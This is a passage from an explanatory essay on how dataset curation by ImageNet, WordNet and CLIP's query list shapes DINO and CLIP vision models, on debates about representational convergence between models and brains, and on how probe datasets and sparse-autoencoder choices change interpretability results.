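The organisers' decision in 2012 to add 90 dog breeds also affects this dataset. At the average class size, those breeds have about 115,000 training photographs. At 32 web images for each photograph, they would add about 3.7 million images. Many of these presumably show dogs, though some will not. Mistakes in collecting the training photographs affect the dataset in the same way. If the training photographs for "black-footed ferret" mostly show pet ferrets, as the validation photographs do, then they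 added about 40,000 images that mostly resemble pet ferrets.

DINOv2's training data almost certainly includes the photographs from ImageNet's offensive person categories, because the 14,197,086 images it took directly are only 36 short of the total for full ImageNet in 2014. Somebody found those photographs by searching for slurs, so the slurs influenced which images DINOv2 learned from, even though it can't learn the words themselves from the photographs.

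Oquab and colleagues write that, unlike earlier work, they used no pretrained encoders, metadata or supervision to filter images. This description is generous, because the network that measured similarity had been trained on full ImageNet, though without the labels, and people had chosen and labelled the contents of the seed datasets.

To test how the selection affected DINOv2, the researchers trained the same design on 142 million web images taken at random from the same source. Accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, which tests species recognition, was 76.4% with the random images and 86.4% with the selected ones, although iNaturalist was not a seed. Accuracy at recognizing types of scene hardly changed, from 67.2% to 67.6%. On ADE20K, which was a seed, the random images gave a slightly better result. Full ImageNet alone reached 85.6% on iNaturalist 2021 with a tenth as many images. The selection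 apparently improved the model mainly on the plants and animals that ImageNet covers well.

### DINOv3 and its successors

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and built a training set with three parts. For the first part, which uses no seed datasets, DINOv2 turned each image into a vector, and an algorithm grouped the vectors into 200 million clusters, then grouped those into larger clusters, with 25,000 at the top level. Sampling evenly from this hierarchy gave 1.689 billion images, with a better balance between common and rare subjects. The second part consists of images similar to those in seed datasets, and the third consists of existing datasets, including ImageNet-1k and full ImageNet.

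DINOv3's training also favors ImageNet-1k, because one step in ten uses only its photographs. Over the first million steps, at 4,096 images per step, these ImageNet-only steps use about 410 million images, so each ImageNet-1k training photograph appears about 320 times on average. The other images appear at most about twice on average. Dogs make up 12% of ImageNet-1k, so its dog photographs account for about 1.2% of the images used in this stage, not counting any dogs from Instagram.

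Clustering also passes on some of the earlier choices, because the algorithm balances subjects as DINOv2 distinguishes them. If DINOv2 spread dogs over 100 clusters and beetles over ten, sampling equally from each cluster would draw about ten times as many dogs as beetles, provided Instagram had enough images of both.

Siméoni and colleagues compared the methods in shorter training runs:

| Training images | ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist 2021 | Finding Paris landmarks |
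|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Instagram images | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Images similar to seeds | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

A model trained on the raw images already reached 84.8% on ImageNet-1k, so most of what a linear classifier needs to separate the ImageNet classes can be learned without using ImageNet to select the training images. Selection mattered much more for species and landmarks. As with DINOv2, the curators' choices had more influence on which finer distinctions the model made well than on whether it could tell common objects apart.

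Newer datasets also depend on earlier models. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a set of 161 million images. About five sixths of them came from a web collection and were chosen for their similarity, as measured by DINOv2, to images in open-source seed datasets. *SigLino* (2025) describes a dataset of 200 million images, balanced by clustering their DINOv3 vectors. Researchers who compare models trained on these datasets with DINOv2 therefore can't treat the training data as independent samples of the visual world.

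### The word list behind CLIP

To build CLIP's training set, Radford and colleagues compiled a list of 500,000 search queries and collected image-text pairs whose text included one of them. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They then added pairs of words that occur together unusually often and the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles. Finally, according to a footnote, they added all WordNet synsets not yet on the list. ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, so this step guaranteed that the list covered all of them.

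The researchers included at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep common subjects from dominating. Because the limit applied to each query, a subject with many queries could still contribute more pairs. If "dog" were the only dog-related query, it could contribute 20,000 pairs, while 118 separate breed queries could contribute up to 2.36 million. Most queries must have fallen far short of the limit, because 400 million pairs across 500,000 queries average only 800 per query, if each pair is counted once. WordNet's effect is hard to isolate because Wikipedia would have supplied many breed names anyway.

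OpenAI never released CLIP's training dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how one project, MetaCLIP, imitated it by reconstructing the list of queries. According to *The Benefits of Balance* (2024), a program then matches each caption against the keywords on the list, counts the matches, and resamples the image-caption pairs to make the counts more even. In *MetaCLIP 2* (2025), Chuang, Li and colleagues extend the list to more than 300 languages using Wikipedia and a multilingual WordNet. They warn that training CLIP on the raw distribution of the web would result in a bad model.

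Fan and colleagues trained their DINOv2 models on two billion images from MetaCLIP. The training used no text, but the dataset included each image only because its caption had matched a term on MetaCLIP's list.

The other imitation, LAION, uses CLIP to filter its image-text pairs. OpenCLIP, which Kisel and colleagues used to check ImageNet's labels, was trained on LAION, so it inherited some of CLIP's biases without using CLIP's list.

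Changing the list of what to look for when collecting images can produce a very different model. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) reports on EntityNet, a dataset of 32.7 million images with an emphasis on living things. A CLIP model trained on EntityNet scored 26.1% on the 10,000 species of iNaturalist 2021, while a model of the same design trained on DataComp-1B, a general web dataset with 1.4 billion images, scored 12.6%. On the ImageNet classes that are not living things, the EntityNet model scored 57.9% and the DataComp-1B model scored 69.1%. The datasets differ in both images and captions, so the comparison does not separate their effects, but both differences followed from the choice of what to look for.

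### What dropping the labels removes

Siméoni and colleagues write that self-supervised features are "not biased toward any specific supervision or task". This is true of the loss in one important respect, since it doesn't reward a DINO model for separating "laptop" from "notebook", or for connecting tigers with tabbies because both carry the label "tiger cat". Training without labels removes accurate class names as well as wrong and arbitrary ones. CLIP has no fixed class list, but it learns the habits of the people who wrote its captions, including what they mention and leave out.

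Training without class labels still requires a choice of images, and for DINOv2 and DINOv3 much of that choice was based on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels also influence the training method. When Oquab and colleagues developed DINOv2, they added changes to an older method one at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet-1k after each. By their account, most self-supervised methods were developed this way. A method that produced equally rich features but separated ImageNet's classes less well might therefore have been rejected. This influence on the method extends even to the version trained on random web images.

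These influences are harder to examine than a class list. Luccioni and Rolnick could ask specialists to check ImageNet's ferrets because the class names and photographs were available. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the images used to train the original CLIP. For DINOv2, the list of seed datasets is public, but it shows only how many images each one contributed. An auditor would have to look at the retrieved images to find out how many show dogs.

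## Whether brains and differently trained models share the same features

If every capable vision model learned the same features regardless of its training data and labels, the dataset makers' choices would matter little. A dog-snout unit would reflect something about dogs, and the 90 breeds added to ImageNet in 2012 would at most have made it form sooner. Researchers have looked for such convergence in single features, in whole models, and between models and brains.

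### Universal features

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues propose universality, the hypothesis that similar features, and similar connections between them, form across models and tasks. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of vision models trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. *Zoom In* argues that if the first layer is so predictable, later layers might be too.

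Their evidence covers two simple features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which both appear in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet. A high-low frequency detector responds to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, and probably helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Simple features are a weak test of whether the choice of labels shapes what a network learns, because labels have little influence on early layers. Maennel and colleagues found much the same first-layer filters after training on random labels as after training on real ones. A dog-snout detector in a network trained without dog labels would be better evidence that features don't depend on the choice of labels.

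Olah and colleagues also warn against relying on correlations between units in different networks. A fur detector and a detector for a dog's body are different features, but they would respond to many of the same photographs. To establish universality, researchers would have to identify the same feature in each network and then show that similar weights produce it. They could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality holds, but would have to study a few important models one at a time if it is mostly false.

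### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we sense.

The claim concerns how a model relates its inputs to one another. If $f(x)$ is the model's vector for input $x$, its kernel is

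$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

which is high when the model treats two inputs as similar. To compare the kernels of two models, Huh and colleagues list each input's nearest neighbours in both models and calculate what share of them the lists have in common. If three of ten neighbours match, the score for that input is 0.3.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should steer large models away from complicated ones that fit the training data equally well.

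They also prove convergence in an idealised world. A model learns to tell observations that occur together from observations paired at random. At the optimum, up to a constant $c$,

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much seeing $x_b$ raises the probability of $x_a$. If pictures and words both record the same events without losing information, this quantity is the same for both, and so is the kernel.

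Under this proof, curators can still influence the kernel a model learns, because the probabilities describe the training data. Suppose that every photograph of a dog shows a snout and a tail, and that no other photograph shows either. If 1% of the photographs show dogs, the pointwise mutual information between snout and tail is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If 12% do, as in ImageNet-1k, it is ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats. Two models would converge on the same kernel only if their data had similar statistics. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to reflect the social biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them.

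"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with different designs, training tasks and datasets. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. The paper also cites an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who used a simple learned connection to join part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places. The combined network still worked well, though early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

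Huh and colleagues then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two kinds of model shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models converge, and that what they share reflects subtle distinctions in human judgements.

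Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's representations matched those of language models more closely than other vision models' did. Further training to classify ImageNet photographs weakened this match, moving CLIP away from the supposed point of convergence. That training changed the images as well as the task, so the class labels may not be the only cause. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that models may converge partly because researchers share preferences about what to build. For example, DINOv2's developers used accuracy on ImageNet to choose between training methods.

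### Disputes about how much converges

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike by chance. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all pairwise similarities at once. For unrelated models, its expected score grows with the ratio of dimensions to test items, so wider models score higher. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs.

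To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which image goes with which caption and recalculate the best match, many times over. They find the level $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA agreement with vision models was 0.86 before this correction and 0.45 after it. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

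You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, find that convergence extends beyond close neighbours but is weaker for distances. They linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections and checked whether different models produced the same links. Agreement on the links generally grew with the models' capability, but it weakened when the links also had to be similar in length. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the original hypothesis is about one of the strictest kinds of agreement, while its evidence, overlap between neighbours, shows one of the weakest kinds.

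Even neighbour overlap depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car in both models, but in a large one it might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between DINOv2 and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

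These disputes are mostly about images and text. Vision models still agreed well with each other in the large collections. Pairs such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and pairs of language models, scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP is better evidence for convergence without class labels, but their training data are not independent. ImageNet guided the selection of most of DINOv2's images, and CLIP's search list included all of WordNet's synsets. Similar designs can also raise the scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

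Class labels may also affect how a model uses what it represents. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word or class, the direction in a hidden layer that most raises the model's score for it. They used some of the class names to fit a rotation from a language model's directions to an ImageNet classifier's, then tested it on 120 other classes. Adding a rotated direction to the classifier's activations multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20, although the classifier had not been trained on text. The classifier's own direction had a much larger effect, and two thirds of the rise also went to related classes in WordNet.

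DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not match the language models in this way, although their activations resembled those of language models. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the match requires training towards meaningful outputs, such as class names. The comparison is imperfect because they had to add a classifier to the DINO models, which have no class scores of their own.

### Same similarities, different units

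Two models can have identical kernels and completely different units. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$\langle Qf(x_i), Qf(x_j) \rangle = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Suppose a network has one unit for dogs and one for cars, so a photograph of a dog gives (1, 0) and a photograph of a car gives (0, 1). Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives a second network, in which the dog gives (0.71, 0.71) and the car gives (−0.71, 0.71). The similarities between photographs are unchanged, so a kernel-based alignment score between the two networks would be perfect. But the second unit now responds equally to dogs and cars. Network Dissection would find a dog unit in the first network and might not find one in the second.

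A sparse autoencoder could still find the dog direction in both networks, because it isn't restricted to single units. But two models can also get a high CKA score while differing in some directions. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. A model could therefore lack features for dog breeds and still score well. To tell whether two models share a feature, researchers need to compare individual features as well as overall similarity.

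### Concepts shared by three models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features by training one sparse autoencoder on three models at once: DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The models share a list of 6,144 concepts, but each has its own encoder $\Psi$ and its own dictionary $D$ of directions. Each training step encodes the activations $A^{(i)}$ of one model and uses the result to reconstruct all three:

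$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

The loss is the total reconstruction error, so the method favours shared concepts, which help to reconstruct all three models.

The researchers measured how evenly each concept is spread across the three models by calculating the entropy $-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the concept's activations that came from model $i$. The entropy is 1 if the concept is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts scored close to 1. Another group scored around 0.6, close to the score of 0.63 (ln 2/ln 3) for a concept that is active equally often in two models and never in the third.

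The shared concepts included yellow, curves, bolts and dog faces. Some concepts were active only in DINOv2, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed from the left or right, and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture. Some concepts specific to SigLIP responded to both a thing and text about it. The training task therefore seems to affect some features even when models share many others.

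The shared concepts also tended to be the most important for reconstructing activations. Part of this correlation probably comes from the measures themselves, since a frequently active concept contributes more to the reconstruction and has more chances to be active in all three models at once.

ImageNet influenced this test as well, because the autoencoder learned its concepts from ImageNet's dog-heavy training photographs. The dog-face concept shows that three models can represent dog faces when given many dog photographs, but they might not give dogs the same prominence in a more balanced collection. The joint training also influenced which concepts the autoencoder learned. Only 23% to 38% of them, depending on the model, had a close match in an autoencoder trained on that model alone.

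### Eight classes against a thousand

If brains and models converge on the same representation, a model's labels should have little effect on how well it matches a brain. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) tested this by keeping ImageNet's photographs and changing the labels. It compared networks trained on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 broad classes with networks of the same design trained on 1,000.

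Mehta and Bonner made the broad labels with a network that was already trained, usually AlexNet or CLIP. They ran 1.26 million photographs through it, found the direction along which its outputs varied most, and split the photographs in half along that direction. Splitting them again along the next direction gave four classes, and a third split gave eight. For CLIP, the first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. They then trained new networks from random weights to predict these labels.

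The comparison used three sets of data:

- fMRI scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes
- electrode recordings from two macaques looking at more than 22,000 pictures of objects
- 4.7 million human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 kinds of object

For each brain region and each network layer, the researchers calculated how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the brain region's set of differences and the network layer's. This method is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). For the human judgements, they used a model that converts the choices into similarities between objects. They chose the best layer of each network using separate pictures or objects, so a chance match couldn't raise the final score.

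Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched activity in the high-level visual cortex of both species at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. Training made little difference in early visual cortex, and the untrained network was the best match for the first visual area in macaques. The eight-class network fit the human judgements clearly better than the 1,000-class network, and captured the relations of 82% of the objects more closely. Networks trained on broad labels for only 10,000 photographs also beat the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. In three newer network designs, training on broad labels again matched or beat training on 1,000 classes.

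Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on the same photographs with the same small number of classes, but divided the photographs by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and colour. These networks matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Having few classes was therefore not enough for a good match, and the difference from the earlier result came from what the labels distinguished. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks reach the same representation whatever their labels.

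The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes also matched human judgements better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, but Mehta and Bonner did not test whether this lead was statistically reliable. The broad-label networks' advantage in matching brain responses also depended on the measure. When Mehta and Bonner used a linear model to reweight each network's features to predict the fMRI responses, networks trained on eight broad classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. Some of the original advantage may therefore come from how heavily the broad-label networks weight broad distinctions, rather than from any additional relevant information they contain.

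The human judgements mostly test broad distinctions. Of the 1,854 objects, 205 are living things, and pairs of two living things make up only 1.2% of all pairs. The 82% figure likewise compares each object with all others, not just similar ones. A network can score well by placing animals near each other and far from tools, even if it can't tell a beagle from a basset hound.

Neural collapse may explain why 1,000 classes do worse here. It makes all classes about equally distant, while people see two breeds of dog as very similar. With eight broad classes, the breeds could stay in the same group. Mehta and Bonner did not test this explanation.

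Nor can their results show what the dog breeds added in 2012 did, because they used the 2010 class list.

### Where the broad labels came from

An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information about a photograph, but the models used to define the classes had trained on far more detailed labels or captions, and the broad labels may have passed on some of what those models learned. Labels derived from DINOv3, which trained without class labels or captions, gave similar results overall, though the two-class and four-class sets did not reliably outperform the 1,000-class labels on human judgements. DINOv3's training data also included ImageNet's photographs.

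Mehta and Bonner partly answered this concern with eight handmade classes that combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the ImageNet classes into these eight by name, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. A network trained on these labels matched human visual cortex as well as the 1,000-class network did, and matched human judgements better. It did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's eight classes.

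The effect therefore does not require a pretrained vision model, but the handmade labels still contain human knowledge. The researchers chose the three distinctions because earlier studies had found that they help organise the visual cortex. They also gave every photograph in an ImageNet class the same label, so they relied on ImageNet's original sorting.

Broad categories taken from WordNet were less effective. Networks trained on them matched visual cortex better than the 1,000-class network only when there were 57 categories, but matched human judgements better with 10 or more. This may be partly because WordNet groups categories by meaning instead of appearance. Mehta and Bonner trained only one network for each set of WordNet labels, so small differences between the sets mean little.

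### Classes chosen to reflect human use

Another approach is to build a dataset around the things people talk about, as Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) did in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*. Their dataset, ecoset, has more than 1.5 million images in 565 classes, which they chose by how often people use the words and how concrete the words are. Networks trained on ecoset matched human high-level visual cortex and behaviour better than networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The two datasets differ in both images and classes, so the improvement could come from either of these curatorial choices.

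Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) compared many existing models with human similarity judgements in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. A model's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched the human judgements, while its training data and training task mattered much more. This counts against the idea that models naturally come to represent things as people do as they get larger. A linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements also improved the match with others, so the models must have contained some of the relevant information but weighted it differently.

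A score can't show which features produce a match. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) applied the odd-one-out task to a network as well as to people and extracted the dimensions that explained each set of choices. The network relied more on visual properties, while people relied more on what things were. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret, but direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences in what they responded to.

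## Keeping the model fixed and changing the interpreter's images and concepts

### One classifier, two probe datasets

If two interpreters describe the same trained network differently, the difference can't come from the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two probe datasets to explain one scene classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. The probe datasets were ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are part of Broden, the dataset used by Network Dissection, and both have labels for objects and their parts.

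Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. In this selection, the first two units got related names and the other three did not:

| Unit | Name and score with ADE20K | Name and score with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant, 0.082 | Potted plant, 0.194 |
| 435 | Runway, 0.071 | Airplane, 0.189 |
| 239 | Pool table, 0.069 | Horse, 0.171 |
| 446 | Pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |
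| 257 | Tent, 0.042 | Bus, 0.279 |

All these scores exceed the usual threshold of 0.04, so unit 239 may respond to both pool tables and horses. But when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked such cases, the concept that scored highest with one dataset usually scored below 0.04 with the other.

Explanations of whole classes changed too. These came from a linear model fitted to predict the classifier's answer from the objects labelled in each image. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dogs helped to explain "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20K.

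For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned two directions for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset. The mean cosine between the paired directions was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The cosine was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Yet the directions recognised their concepts well in the datasets they were learned from.

### How the probe images change the answer

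Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is how often each concept appears. Dogs are in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. They did not test this explanation, but a calculation shows how it could work for Network Dissection.

The method builds each unit's mask from the 0.5% of positions where the unit is most active. Suppose a unit detects dogs perfectly. If dogs appear in 12% of the images and fill a quarter of each, they cover 3% of all pixels. The mask then falls entirely on dogs, and the unit's score is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. If dogs appear in 0.5% of the images and fill only 2% of each, they cover 0.01% of the pixels. The mask still includes every dog, but 98% of it falls on other things, and the score drops to 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.04, so the unit no longer counts as a dog detector, and it may be named after something else in the mask.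 Even a perfect detector can pass the threshold only if its concept covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels.

The direction TCAV finds for a concept depends on what else appears in the example pictures. Suppose one unit measures the amount of dog plus the amount of grass in a picture, and a second unit measures only grass. If dogs appear equally often on and off grass, the direction (1, −1) isolates dogs by subtracting the grass. If every dog is on grass and the pictures without dogs have no grass, dog pictures have activations of (2, 1) and the rest have (0, 0), so a classifier would learn the direction (2, 1). The cosine between these directions is only 0.32, though each separates dogs perfectly in its own dataset. An empty lawn would also score higher than a dog indoors along the second direction. A low cosine therefore doesn't mean that the network represents dogs in two different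 ways.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training images. This makes the explanation more relevant to how the model normally behaves. For an ImageNet classifier, though, about one probe image in eight would then show a dog, so the interpreter would repeat the choices of ImageNet's curators.

### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. Besides excluding labels with fewer than ten images, Broden's makers merged labels so that each corresponds to an English word and dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top". GoogLeNet has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, but Broden has no labels to distinguish them. Similarly, unit 239 in the scene classifier might respond to something that pool tables and horses share, such as a broad shape on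 four legs, for which neither probe dataset has a label.

The method also looks for concepts only in single units. Bau and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation can be undone, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The drop is evidence that AlexNet's own units are unusually well aligned with nameable concepts. It also shows that checking only single units can produce a low count even when the network represents more concepts.

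A concept on the interpreter's list may still be a poor explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, then found that all five are harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network can recognise bathrooms more easily than bathtubs, it may not be using bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. However, the researchers measured difficulty with features from a network trained on ImageNet, and features from another network could change which concepts seem easy to learn.

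Longer lists would cover more concepts, but people struggle to use them. In one study, 125 participants recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation contained eight concepts, and 56.8% when it contained 32. Most wanted no more than 32, while Broden has 1,197. Even explanations with eight concepts helped little. Participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time with these explanations and 60.0% with example images.

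Open-vocabulary methods such as MILAN have no fixed list of concepts, so they could in principle distinguish left-facing from right-facing dog heads. MILAN is instead limited by what people noticed and had words for when they wrote the descriptions it learned from. It also still depends on its probe images, so a larger vocabulary will not help if a unit responds to something that none of them show.

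### Which images the dictionary learns from

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no concept list, but they learn their dictionaries from a model's responses to particular images, often those of ImageNet-1k. The benefit of adding a dictionary entry depends on how often it is useful. Suppose an entry for beagles would reduce the squared reconstruction error by 10 on each beagle photograph. Beagles make up about 0.1% of ImageNet-1k, so the entry would reduce the average error by 0.01. With the same vision model but a collection in which beagles were a tenth as common, the entry would reduce the average error by only 0.001, and an SAE with a limited dictionary might learn an entry for something else.

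The images also affect how people name features. ImageNet-1k has 118 dog classes and about 100 classes of other mammals. If a feature responded equally to all mammals, nearly nine of the 16 ImageNet photographs that activated it most would show dogs, on average, and an interpreter could easily mistake it for a dog feature.

A direct test would be to train two SAEs on the same frozen model, one using ImageNet-1k and the other using an image set with fewer dogs, and compare their dictionary entries for dogs. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did part of this test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained separate SAEs on CLIP's responses to CUB, a set of bird photographs, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and measured how well the entries matched human annotations. For one common SAE design, the match on CUB was best with 512 entries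 and declined with larger dictionaries, while on COCO it stayed level or kept improving as the dictionary grew.

Klotz and colleagues suggest that COCO needs more entries because its scenes are more varied. But CUB's annotations describe details such as the pattern on a bird's belly, while COCO's name whole objects, so the standard for judging the entries changed along with the training images.

### What sparsity does to general features

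The sparsity penalty can also create gaps in a feature. Suppose a model represents a beagle as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "beagle" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. An SAE with an entry for each would activate both at a strength of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry pointing along the sum of the two directions could reconstruct the beagle at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors the single entry, but the dog entry then doesn't activate on beagles.

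If the SAE's training images include enough photographs of a dog breed for that breed to get its own feature, the general dog feature may stop activating on that breed, an effect known as feature absorption. An interpreter would then find a dog feature that misses some breeds, although the model represents those breeds as dogs. ImageNet's many dog breeds could therefore make a vision model look as if it had a less general concept of dogs than it does.

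In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that absorption is a widespread problem. They trained six kinds of SAE on CC3M, a set of web images with captions, and linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. They also found a softer form, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens.

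For CLIP, the hierarchy depended heavily on the kind of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Greatest depth, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active entries (TopK) | 2,120 | 3.7 |
| Fixed groups of entries | 974 | 2.7 |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 5.7 |
| Hierarchy built into the design | 6,137 | 2.0 |

The sixth kind of SAE produced no hierarchy. The kind with a built-in hierarchy included the most features, but its specific features were often no more specific than the general ones above them. The patterns were similar when Grandien and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv2 or the image encoder of Google's Gemma 4. They conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how the SAEs are trained. If so, a shallow hierarchy in an SAE is weak evidence that the underlying model's hierarchy is also shallow.

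The model can still affect what the groups contain. One of CLIP's general features covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because captions use the word "pool" for several of these. Another grouped angels with birds. WordNet would separate these, but CLIP could plausibly have learned to group them from captions and pictures.

### How sparse the dictionary should be

Researchers choose how many entries an SAE can use for each image, and this choice affects how coherent its features seem. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured coherence with a score that is high when a feature's most activating images resemble one another. If $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is the weighted average

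$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j \, \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j}$$

where "sim" is the similarity between two images according to another vision model, usually DINOv2. Suppose a feature has activations of 1 on two photographs of koalas and 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.92/1.2, or about 0.77.

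With SAEs trained on CLIP's responses to ImageNet, the average score was 0.37 when only one entry could be active per image and 0.07 when 50 could be. But the single entry captured 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's activations, while the 50 captured 74.9%. An interpreter could therefore describe the same CLIP layer as a set of fairly clear concepts or mixtures, depending on how many entries could be active.

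The score reflects human judgement to some extent. When Pach and colleagues showed people the top images for two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing, their answers matched the score 79.0% of the time. But using DINOv2 to measure how similar the images are may penalise concepts that only CLIP groups together. DINOv2 might rate photographs of the Brazilian flag and a pavement in Rio as dissimilar, so a good "Brazil" feature could get a low score.

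### Concepts that span several patches

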